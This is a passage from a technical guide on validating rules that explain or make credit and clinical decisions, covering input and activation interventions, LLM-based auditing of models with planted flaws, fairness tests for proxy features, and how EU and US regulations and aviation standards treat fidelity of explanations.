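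Interventions can also create applicants who could not exist. If the lender raises someone's income but leaves her debt ratio unchanged, it has also raised her debt repayments without recording it. Some of these combinations may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output for them may reveal little about how it treats real people. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally defines an intervention as valid only if the model's training included such altered inputs or prepared the model for them. Few lenders train networks that way, but a validator can at least check whether a result also holds among the altered applicants who resemble real ones, such as the 20 people in the table whose two entries differ.

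### Changing the network's internal values

A validator with access to the network's internals can also change its activations, the numbers that units pass to one another. The usual method is ablation, which replaces a unit's output with a fixed value such as zero or the unit's average output.

The two-unit network from the solver example weighs debt ratios above 0.40 (unit a) against incomes above 80 (unit b) and refuses anyone whose score, 100a − 0.5b − 4, is at least 0. Suppose unit b's average output across all applicants is 2.

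| Applicant | Normal score | Score with b set to 0 | Score with b set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 0.46, income 90 | −3, approve | 2, refuse | 1, refuse |
| Ratio 0.44, income 60 | 0, refuse | 0, refuse | −1, approve |

The first applicant gets her loan because of unit b, so her high income did offset her debts. The second applicant's result depends on which value replaces unit b's output. The unit is off for her, so setting it to zero changes nothing, but setting it to its average turns her refusal into an approval. A validator who tried only the average could wrongly conclude that her income had counted against her.

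The same difficulty arises in language models. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine which earlier words influence the processing of each word. Its results on the language model Pythia-410M depend partly on what replaces a head's output. Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so every ablation experiment needs to compare the selected parts with random ones. The study did this using random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers, and the selected heads mattered more.

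Ablating a component tests whether the network needs it. To test whether a group of components is enough, a researcher keeps the group and ablates the rest. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) scores neurons that do arithmetic this way:

faithfulness = (score with only the group kept − score with everything ablated) / (normal score − score with everything ablated)

If the three scores were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, the group would recover 0.6 of a possible 0.8, or 75%. In that study, however, the attention heads and earlier layers kept working while the neurons outside the group were replaced by averages. A high score therefore means that the group's neurons are enough when most of the model still works.

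Intervening on a network's internals can show which part produces a decision, which changing the inputs can't do. The third lender rarely needs that much detail, because its rules are about debts, incomes and jobs, and it can test them by changing the inputs. Internal tests are necessary when a rule describes a component of the model, as many recent rules for language models do.

### Replacing attention heads with programs

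An accurate, readable description of an attention head doesn't show that the model needs that head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that models often perform just as well without heads whose patterns make linguistic sense, and that some essential heads are hard to interpret.

Several recent methods therefore make intervention part of the extraction. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a small transformer as an equivalent program, then intervene to find a small part of the program that is enough for the task. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) proposes rules from a model's behaviour, then uses ablation to find neurons that control that behaviour.

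Friedman and colleagues altered input texts to find conditions missing from their rules for GPT-2 small. One internal feature became active when "com" followed "://", apparently marking the end of web addresses, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppressed it. To test such exceptions in the first layer, the researchers took texts that matched a rule and added one to four copies of the suppressing word at the start. On average, the feature's activity fell further with each copy. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the feature most strongly would probably miss the exception, because those texts usually lack the suppressing word.

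The most direct test is to remove a component of the model and run its description instead. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this for attention heads. They recorded how strongly each head linked each word to the others in a collection of simple children's stories. For each head, a language model received a summary of these links and wrote a short Python program to predict them from the text alone. After one round of corrections, they had 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, at a cost of about $150.

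The match between a program and an attention head is the overlap of their attention patterns, where 100% means identical. Each head's score is its overlap with the best-matching program in the whole library for that model. The main text gives average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, but an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head. Many of the successful programs are very simple and direct most of the attention to the first word.

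Next, the researchers replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the best matches. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. In one control, the researchers used programs from the wrong category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after only 5–10% of the heads had been replaced. In another, they switched heads off, which raised perplexity much less than the wrong programs did. Switching heads off still raised it more than the chosen programs did in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

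Switching heads off is a more useful control than replacing them with a wrong program. A wrong program sends attention to the wrong places, so it can do more harm than an absent head, and it is easy for the extracted program to do better. If a model works equally well with the extracted program and with the heads switched off, the experiment hasn't shown that the program describes anything the model needs. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have barely needed the first heads they replaced.

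They also tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found no significant drop in scores with up to 30–40% of heads replaced. They conclude that programs can almost completely capture what those heads do. The controls don't support so strong a conclusion. Models with deleted heads scored almost the same as models with programs until about half the heads were deleted or replaced in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs preserve something useful. Even in those tests, a program replaces only a head's attention pattern, and the original network still supplies the information that the head moves.

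### A blinded audit with planted flaws

These experiments can show that a model uses a feature, but a validator also needs to recognise when the model shouldn't use it. It is hard to measure how well validators do this on ordinary models, because nobody has a complete list of those models' faults. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, addressed this by planting faults deliberately.

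They used records from a large stroke trial to train eight models, four types for each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. From each they made three flawed copies, for a total of 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. The flaws changed the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk:

- In one copy, a subgroup such as women with a particular visual defect had its log-odds lowered by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
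- In another, an established risk factor such as age had its effect reversed.
- In the third, the log-odds jumped up or down by 1 at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could get predictions for any patients it invented, but it couldn't see inside the models. It was told which three types of problem to look for, but not that anyone had planted flaws. It had to return a list of problems and a surrogate, a formula that imitates the model's predictions. A program judged the answers by rules Liu and Yang had fixed before the first audit.

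The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 models, and the auditor found the flaw in 23 of them. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for exactly these types of flaw found all 24.

False alarms were much more common than misses. The auditor reported 1,132 problems, of which 1,089 could be checked against the models, and 655 of those (60%) failed the check. Most of the failures weren't inventions:

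| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Liu and Yang introduced the last three categories after seeing the results, so the boundaries between them are less reliable than the overall failure rate.

When a model had a serious flaw, the auditor ranked that flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those runs its top-ranked problem couldn't be found in the model. A hospital that didn't already know whether its model was flawed would therefore have to check even the top item, which it could do easily with more queries and without patient outcomes.

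### Faithful surrogates and missed flaws

An auditor that imitates a model more closely might find more of its flaws. Liu and Yang measured the mean absolute difference in log-odds between each surrogate and its model, so lower figures mean closer imitation. For comparison, they included an analyst's surrogate fitted by a standard statistical method.

| Type of model | Language model's surrogate | Analyst's surrogate | Planted flaws the language model found |
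|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.077 | 5 of 6 |
| Explainable boosting machine (adds up a curve for each input and some pairs) | 0.085 | 0.155 | 6 of 6 |
| Boosted trees | 0.141 | 0.209 | 6 of 6 |
| Neural network | 0.269 | 0.302 | 6 of 6 |
| All | 0.126 | 0.186 | 23 of 24 |

For a patient with a predicted risk near 50%, the overall figures amount to errors of about 3 percentage points for the language model's surrogates and 5 for the analyst's. The language model's surrogates were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. The comparison doesn't show which of the two would find more flaws, because the analyst's surrogate wasn't used to look for any.

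The auditor found every flaw in the neural networks, which it imitated worst, and missed only one flaw, in a logistic regression, the type it imitated best. This shows that a faithful surrogate isn't enough to find every flaw, though one miss is too few to show that faithfulness makes no difference. The missed flaw reversed the effect of a disorder of visual and spatial perception, changing the log-odds of 18% of patients by an average of 0.58. If the auditor's surrogates had given this disorder its normal effect, they would have been wrong by about 0.10 on average for that model. That alone would have raised the average error for the eight logistic regressions to 0.013, above the reported 0.010. The auditor therefore probably described the reversed effect at least partly correctly, but didn't recognise it as a flaw.

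Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave a language model the weights of small networks that were supposed to follow the written rules of a clinical protocol. The model correctly named the rule that had stopped working in 12 of 12 networks and located a shifted threshold in 3 of 3. But it couldn't reliably report that a sound network had no faults, and Nusrat and Nusrat say this rules out using the model to clear networks for clinical use. Liu and Yang's auditor has the same weakness. Both are better suited to suggesting faults for someone to check than to certifying that a network has none.

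The planted flaws were also large, and the instructions named their types. Liu and Yang point out that the experiment doesn't show what the auditor would find if nobody told it what to look for.

They did ask a more open question about the clean models, namely which relationships were unexpected and whether those also held in patients who joined the trial later. Of 601 such relationships, 11% held, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. Much of what the auditor accurately described was apparently noise that the models had learned. Testing on later patients is a good way to identify noise, but a relationship that passes can still be a dangerous basis for decisions.

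### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that Cooper and colleagues reported in 1997. They compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method learned rules directly from the patient records, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

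*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) made the case widely known. The rule described a real pattern in the records. Caruana (2017) explains that people with asthma tended to seek care earlier, and that doctors considered them at very high risk if they had pneumonia. Doctors treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, which lowered their death rate.

The rule was dangerous because it did not account for the effect of treatment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma, 20% of patients with asthma who get ordinary care, and 5% of patients with asthma who get intensive care. If nearly all patients with asthma get intensive care, their recorded death rate will be about 5%, and a model trained on these records will rank them among the safest patients. If a hospital then uses the model to send them home, they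 lose the treatment that kept their risk low, and their death rate could rise to 20%.

The first two of the validator's questions wouldn't expose this fault. If a network had learned the same pattern, the asthma rule could match its outputs closely, and changing "asthma" to "no asthma" would raise the network's predicted risk, confirming that it used the feature. The rule would also hold in later patients as long as hospitals kept treating them the same way. The fault appears only when someone asks what the prediction is for, because the pattern is sound for forecasting deaths under existing care but not for deciding who needs that care.

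The project's researchers found the rule by training a different method on the same data, not by extracting it from a neural network. They rejected the networks because the networks had probably learned the same pattern. That was a sensible precaution for patients, but the rule was indirect evidence of what the networks had learned. Changing the asthma entry in a network's input tests more directly whether it has learned the pattern.

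### What expert review can catch

A doctor could recognise the asthma rule as dangerous because it was written in readable form and contradicted medical knowledge. Other dangerous rules may be unreadable or may not contradict anything experts already know.

According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary by Caruana, the networks of the 1990s had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk from pneumonia. Nobody noticed because the rule learner had produced no rules about those conditions. The researchers discovered the pattern years later, when they trained a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, which let them inspect every feature.

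A reviewer of extracted rules faces the same problem, because a short rule set leaves out most of what a network does. The third lender can reduce this problem by giving its credit officers more than the four rules. It can raise and lower each input, including those no rule mentions, for a sample of applicants and list how many of the network's decisions change in each direction. If the list shows that a recent bankruptcy makes approval more likely, an officer will want to know why, even if no rule mentions bankruptcy.

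The other type of error is harder to catch because it looks reasonable. Suppose most of the low earners in the lender's records who had been in their jobs a long time repaid because their employers deducted the repayments from their wages. The network learns to approve low earners with at least five years in the job, and Rule 3 describes this faithfully. A credit officer who reads Rule 3 will probably agree with it, since a steady job seems a good sign, and the lender will then approve people whose employers make no deductions.

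Expert review therefore works best on rules that surprise the expert. To judge other rules, reviewers need information that isn't in the rule, such as who made the earlier decisions and whether this group received different treatment. It helps to ask of every rule, "What else was different about these people?" Experts can also reject a surprising rule that is sound, and they often disagree with one another, as the specialists who judged MYCIN did.

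Finding such a fault doesn't by itself show how to correct it. If a developer deletes the asthma feature, the network may infer much of the same information from other entries, such as asthma medication. The developer could instead set the effect of asthma by hand, but if nearly every asthma patient received extra care, the records contain little evidence of the risk without that care. The correct value then has to come from medical knowledge or another study.

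### When a plausible rule set hides a protected feature

In the late-fee example, a rule with 98% fidelity named a feature that the network did not use and omitted the one it did. A rule set can likewise omit race or sex and still match a discriminatory model's decisions if other facts in the records are closely related to the omitted feature. A high fidelity score is then no evidence that the model is fair, and harmless-looking rules may reassure the people checking for discrimination.

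Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this reassurance on 41 law students familiar with bail decisions. The model predicted which defendants were too risky to release and used race and gender. Each student saw either the model or one of three rule sets describing it, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
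|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules that mentioned race and gender | 98.9% | 10% |
| First rule set without race or gender | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second rule set without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students were judging the same model, and the three rule sets had almost the same fidelity. The students' written reasons confirm that they mainly looked for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the rules showed correlations and not causes, but this evidently had little effect. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a difference between roughly one in ten and seven or more in ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

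In a separate test, six other participants from the same pool could explore different explanations of the model, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to show that exploration solves the problem, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. A reviewer who can ask how the model treats defendants of different races doesn't have to rely on whichever features a rule set includes.

Accurate explanations can also fail. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) asked 350 people recruited online to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. Each participant received predictions from a model deliberately trained to be biased against women. The model used gender directly for some participants and, for others, the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart of how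 much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

The charts helped people notice the bias when gender appeared in them, but not when the bias came through the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women, which made their decisions less fair, even among those who were better at recognising that the model was unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the predictions. The charts also made people more accurate, but accuracy was measured against data in which the researchers had made women less likely to repay.

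Telling people about the bias helped in some conditions. When the bias came through the university, participants without charts became more aware of it after being told that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women, but their decisions didn't become significantly fairer. For participants who also had charts, the same information made their decisions fairer too. These participants were members of the public reading charts, so professional reviewers of rule sets might do better, though the law students' results give little reason to assume so.

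A validator should therefore test the model for discrimination instead of relying on anyone's impression of its rules. The simplest test changes the protected feature and checks whether the decision changes, but it finds nothing if the feature isn't among the model's inputs. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, also change whatever depends on the protected feature. One of their examples is a hiring program that uses only the rank of an applicant's college, where 1 is best, and her years of experience. It hires her if the college ranks 5 or better, or if

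experience − college rank > −5

In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the college rank. An applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16 has a score of −3, so the program hires her. If she belonged to the group, her college would rank 21 and her score would be −8, so the program would reject her. Changing only the ethnicity on her file would have no effect, because the program never reads it. Among 30,000 simulated applicants, Akash and colleagues found 2,250 whose decision changed when they altered both ethnicity and college rank.

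They then extracted rules from these comparisons to show where the discrimination occurred. One rule covered 301 of the 2,250 cases. These applicants all had middling experience and came from a narrow range of colleges. A validator can learn more about discrimination from such rules than from rules that only predict who gets hired.

The third lender could run a similar test on years in the job, since people who take time off to care for children may have shorter records. It would have to estimate how much shorter, whereas Akash and colleagues knew the exact effect because they wrote it into their simulation. If the lender estimates that caring for children costs applicants two years, it would change a low earner's record from four years in her job to six, and Rule 3 would approve her instead of Rule 4 refusing her. The lender should run both versions of her record through the network, because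 its decisions may differ from the rules, and repeat the test with one year and three years to see how much the result depends on the estimate.

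## Laws and standards that apply to each kind of rule

The law may require a lender to run some of these tests, while others are only good practice. Which ones are required depends first on whether the rules make the decision or only explain a model that makes it. If the rules make the decision, the validator has to show that their decisions are right and lawful. If they only explain a model, the validator has to show that they describe it correctly and provide separate evidence for the model itself.

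### Rules that decide and rules that explain

The first two lenders use software to apply their rules to every application, and the rules determine the outcome. A refusal letter that quotes the rule gives the true reason as long as the software runs the rule as quoted. The third lender uses its rules both to explain the network's online refusals and to decide branch applications, so it needs two validation files for one rule set.

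Whether rules make decisions or explain them depends on how the lender uses them, not on where they came from. Suppose the first lender buys a network but keeps quoting its committee's rules in refusal letters. Those handwritten rules are now explanations, and the lender has to measure their fidelity to a network they weren't derived from. If the third lender switches off its network, its extracted rules become deciding rules everywhere.

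### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to "AI systems", which infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. The Act therefore probably does not cover the first lender's four rules.

But the same recital includes systems that infer from knowledge people have encoded. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. People wrote all of MYCIN's rules, but it would probably count because it chained them together to reach conclusions about each patient. This boundary is hard to defend technically, since a developer can often flatten a chain of rules into a single table that makes the same decisions. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's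 Court of Justice can settle the point.

The second lender's software inferred its rules from past decisions, so the rules were not defined by people alone. The Act probably applies, even though the finished rules never change. Rules synthesised from a complete formal specification are harder to classify, because the people who wrote the specification had already determined every decision. A committee that approved learned rules might claim to have defined them. If courts accepted that argument, any company could avoid the Act by approving a model's output, so a lender shouldn't rely on it.

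The third lender's network is clearly an AI system. The rules extracted from it probably are too if branch software applies them, but staff who apply them from a printed sheet are not using a machine-based system.

The EU AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires such a system to be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used. Article 13 requires that the organisation using the system be able to interpret its output. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or mentions fidelity. But a lender that relied on extracted rules to satisfy Article 13 would struggle to defend rules that reproduced only 55 of its network's 100 refusals.

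These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028.

When a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it formally applied from 2 August 2026. However, the article that determines which systems are high-risk was postponed, so it is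 unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to automated decisions even when people wrote the rules. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing an online credit application. A lender may make such decisions only on certain grounds, for example when a contract requires them, and must let the applicant contest the decision and have a person intervene. Article 15 entitles the applicant to meaningful information about the logic involved.

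An online refusal at any of the three lenders falls under these articles. A branch decision may fall outside them if staff have real authority to depart from the rules. If a clerk only reads the answer off a sheet, the evidence of human judgement is weaker. In 2023 the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a decision can fall under Article 22 even when a person signs it.

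In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula would not, because most people couldn't understand it. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services about the ruling within two weeks.

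The first two lenders can comply by quoting the rule that applied, in plain language. Compliance is harder for the third lender because extracted rules are not literally the procedure its network applied. On a strict reading, they could never satisfy the Court, even if they matched the network on every input. But the Court also wanted a concise and intelligible explanation, and most networks can't be explained that way without some simplification. The more sensible reading is that a lender may simplify the procedure as long as it doesn't misdescribe it.

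The late-fee rule would fail this test despite its 98% fidelity, because the network never used late fees. The two-input network from the solver example fails less obviously. For incomes up to 80, it refuses anyone with a debt ratio of at least 0.44, but the threshold in Rule 1 is 0.45. Suppose it refuses an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 0.46, and her refusal letter quotes Rule 1. She pays off enough debt to lower her ratio to 0.445 and applies again, but the network still refuses her. The letter was right about which factor led to the refusal but wrong about how much it had to change.

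The judgment sets no minimum fidelity. Each claim concerns the decision about one person, so a lender could hardly defend a wrong explanation by showing that 93% of its decisions matched the rules.

### US guidance on model risk

American bank regulators have long expected banks to manage "model risk", the risk of losses from relying on faulty or misused models. The main text was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued a matching bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

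The new text is weaker than many validators may expect. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if a bank's poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the document attached to the letter, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind their design or use. The same four loan rules could therefore fall on either side of the line:

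- At the first lender, they are outside the guidance if the committee took them from its lending policy. If it chose 0.45 because an analysis showed defaults rising sharply there, the exclusion is doubtful.
- At the second lender, a search that merely reproduces past decisions may involve no statistical theory. If the lender justifies the rules by a statistical bound on their errors, it has given them one.
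- At the third lender, the network is a model. The extracted rules are deterministic, but they owe their thresholds to a statistical model, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

Extraction can carry errors in the network's training data into the rules. A bank could object that four short rules are not complex and that "approve" is not a quantitative estimate, but the errors do the same harm whatever the bank calls the rules.

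For models within its scope, the guidance describes three kinds of evidence, which the bank gathers by examining the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. People with enough expertise, independence and authority to bring about change should challenge the work. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider further analysis. The third lender needs to do this before it sends its letter-writing rules to the branches.

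The guidance lists "interpretability measures" as possible evidence that a model's design is sound, which is the closest it comes to addressing fidelity. It doesn't discuss how to check whether those measures describe the model correctly. It also lets each bank set its own performance thresholds, with stricter validation for models that matter more to the business.

The guidance excludes generative AI, though the regulators expect banks to manage it through their own controls. The OCC bulletin announced a future request for information on banks' use of AI. For now, the guidance gives banks no specific advice on validating loan rules drafted by a language model.

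### Accurate reasons for refusing credit

Unlike the model-risk guidance, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, are binding, and they require lenders to explain why they refused credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must give the principal reasons, but it doesn't have to explain how or why each one counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

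The commentary ties the reasons to the way the lender made the decision:

| How the lender decided | Reasons it must give |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring system | Factors the system scored, leaving out no principal reason |
| A person's judgement | Factors that person actually reviewed |
| Scoring, then judgement | Factors from the stage the applicant failed, or from both if her score was inconclusive |
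| Automatic refusal for one factor | That specific factor |

At the first two lenders, Rule 1 works like an automatic refusal, so the lenders must name the debt ratio in the letter. For an online refusal, the third lender must name factors the network scored. For a branch refusal, it must name the factors in the rules that staff applied, or the officer's own reasons if an officer overruled those rules.

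The late-fee letter would therefore be inaccurate in the United States as well. The letter about the debt ratio of 0.46 might be acceptable if it said only "debt ratio", because that factor affected the decision and the commentary doesn't require a threshold. An American lender mainly needs to know that its rules name the right factors, while a European lender that tells applicants what would have changed the result also needs accurate thresholds.

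The commentary allows some choice in how a lender selects reasons from a credit score. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. Another uses the average among all applicants. In both, the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The invented scores below show that the two methods can disagree:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
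|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 12 | 20 | 8 | 18 | 6 |
| Income | 14 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 10 |
| Years in job | 9 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 3 |

The first method ranks the debt ratio highest, and the second ranks income highest. A lender may use either, or any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to one of them. The CFPB sets no numerical threshold for "substantially similar". A validator could run an extraction method and both standard methods on a sample of refusals and report how often they select the same factors. This comparison only works if the model has a separate score for each factor, which most networks don't.

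The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed this problem more directly. It confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation's accuracy. Few official texts come so close to requiring a fidelity test. The CFPB withdrew the circular and 66 other documents in May 2025, but the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute the circular's reasoning. Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons, so the footnote remains a sensible guide even though it has no official standing.

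Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could be unlawful because of its unequal results. They also changed the rules on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes, but not the duty to give reasons. A lender still has reason to test for features that stand in for race or sex, because deliberately using such a feature is still discrimination and state laws may be stricter.

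Under Regulation B, a rule's origin matters if the rule uses the applicant's age. According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a system may score age only if it is statistically sound and derived from data comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants. The third lender's network learned from repayment records, so rules extracted from it might qualify after proper statistical validation. The committee's rules would not qualify. The second lender's probably wouldn't either, because its synthesiser learned from staff approvals rather than repayment records.

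### US rules for clinical software

In medicine, the law can affect whether software must show the basis for its recommendations. Since 2016, American law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so it doesn't need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth and final criterion, that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

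The FDA's current interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that it doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence. The four criteria apply equally to rules written by specialists, produced by a synthesiser or extracted from a network.

A rule's origin still affects how easily software can meet the fourth criterion. If a hospital's software uses a few readable rules to recommend treatment, a doctor can read the rule that applied and reject it, as she might reject "asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia". If a network makes the recommendation and the screen shows a rule extracted from the network, she can review only the rule. If the recommendation had a different basis, she hasn't reviewed that basis, however sensible the rule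 looks. The criterion therefore makes little sense unless the explanation is faithful, but it includes no test or numerical threshold for fidelity.

Software that fails any of the criteria may be a medical device, and the evidence the FDA wants then depends mainly on the risk to patients. The FDA used to have a general guide to that evidence, which covered whether the software's output had a valid link to the patient's condition, whether the software calculated the output correctly, and whether using it achieved the intended clinical result. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew this guide on 7 January 2026. The three questions are still useful for planning a validation, but a manufacturer can't present them as current FDA policy.

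### Aviation standards

Aviation has the most detailed demands for handwritten rules. Regulators accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as a way to show that airborne software is safe enough. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could cause. At the most critical level, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, trace the code back to requirements, and reach the condition coverage described for Rule 2. Developers must explain or remove any code that has no requirement behind it.

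Under DO-178C, a developer who synthesises rules can either check the output as thoroughly as if a person had written it, or qualify the synthesiser, which means producing evidence that the tool is reliable enough for its output to skip some checks. Qualifying a tool that searches through millions of programs is a lot of work, so checking the output will usually be easier. A supplement to the standard also allows formal proofs in place of some tests, which suits rules that come from a specification.

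Rules extracted from a network are harder to trace to requirements. A developer can link each line of code to an extracted rule, but if a reviewer asks why a threshold is 0.45, the developer can only say that the network behaved that way. The developer would have to justify the threshold independently and adopt it as a requirement. Code coverage is a poor measure of how well the network itself has been tested, because the network's software repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input. A handful of tests can run every line while covering little of the network's behaviour.

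This mismatch is why the industry began work on a separate standard. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, contrast functions inferred from data with those that engineers code from requirements. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been drafting a process for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. The standard does not appear to have been published by early October 2026, so developers should not yet plan on using it to get approval.

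The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing its own rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed proposed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) and a proposed third issue of its concept paper. The specifications would adapt the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation. In the second issue of the concept paper, which covers machine learning that assists or works with people, EASA asks applicants to ensure that explanations for users are valid. EASA is directly asking for something like fidelity, but it sets no minimum figure, and the concept paper is guidance, not law.

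### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Rules written by people | Synthesised rules | Extracted rules | Fidelity of an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Simple rules outside, some expert systems inside | Probably inside if learned from examples | Network inside, rules probably inside if software applies them | Not mentioned |
| GDPR | Applies to fully automated decisions | Same | Same | Must describe the procedure actually applied |
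| US model-risk guidance | Outside unless a statistical, economic or financial theory supports them | Depends on the same test | Network inside, rules probably inside | Interpretability can count as evidence |
| Regulation B | Letter names factors in the rules | Same | Letter names factors the network scored, or those in the rules if they decide | Reasons must be accurate |
| FDA decision-support criteria | Doctor must be able to review the basis | Same | Same, but the displayed rule may not be the real basis | Implied by independent review |
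| DO-178C | Trace to requirements and test | Check the output or qualify the tool | Each threshold needs a requirement | Not addressed |

None of these six frameworks sets a minimum fidelity, so neither 90% nor 95% is a regulatory standard, and a validator has to justify the threshold some other way.

### Justifying a threshold from harm

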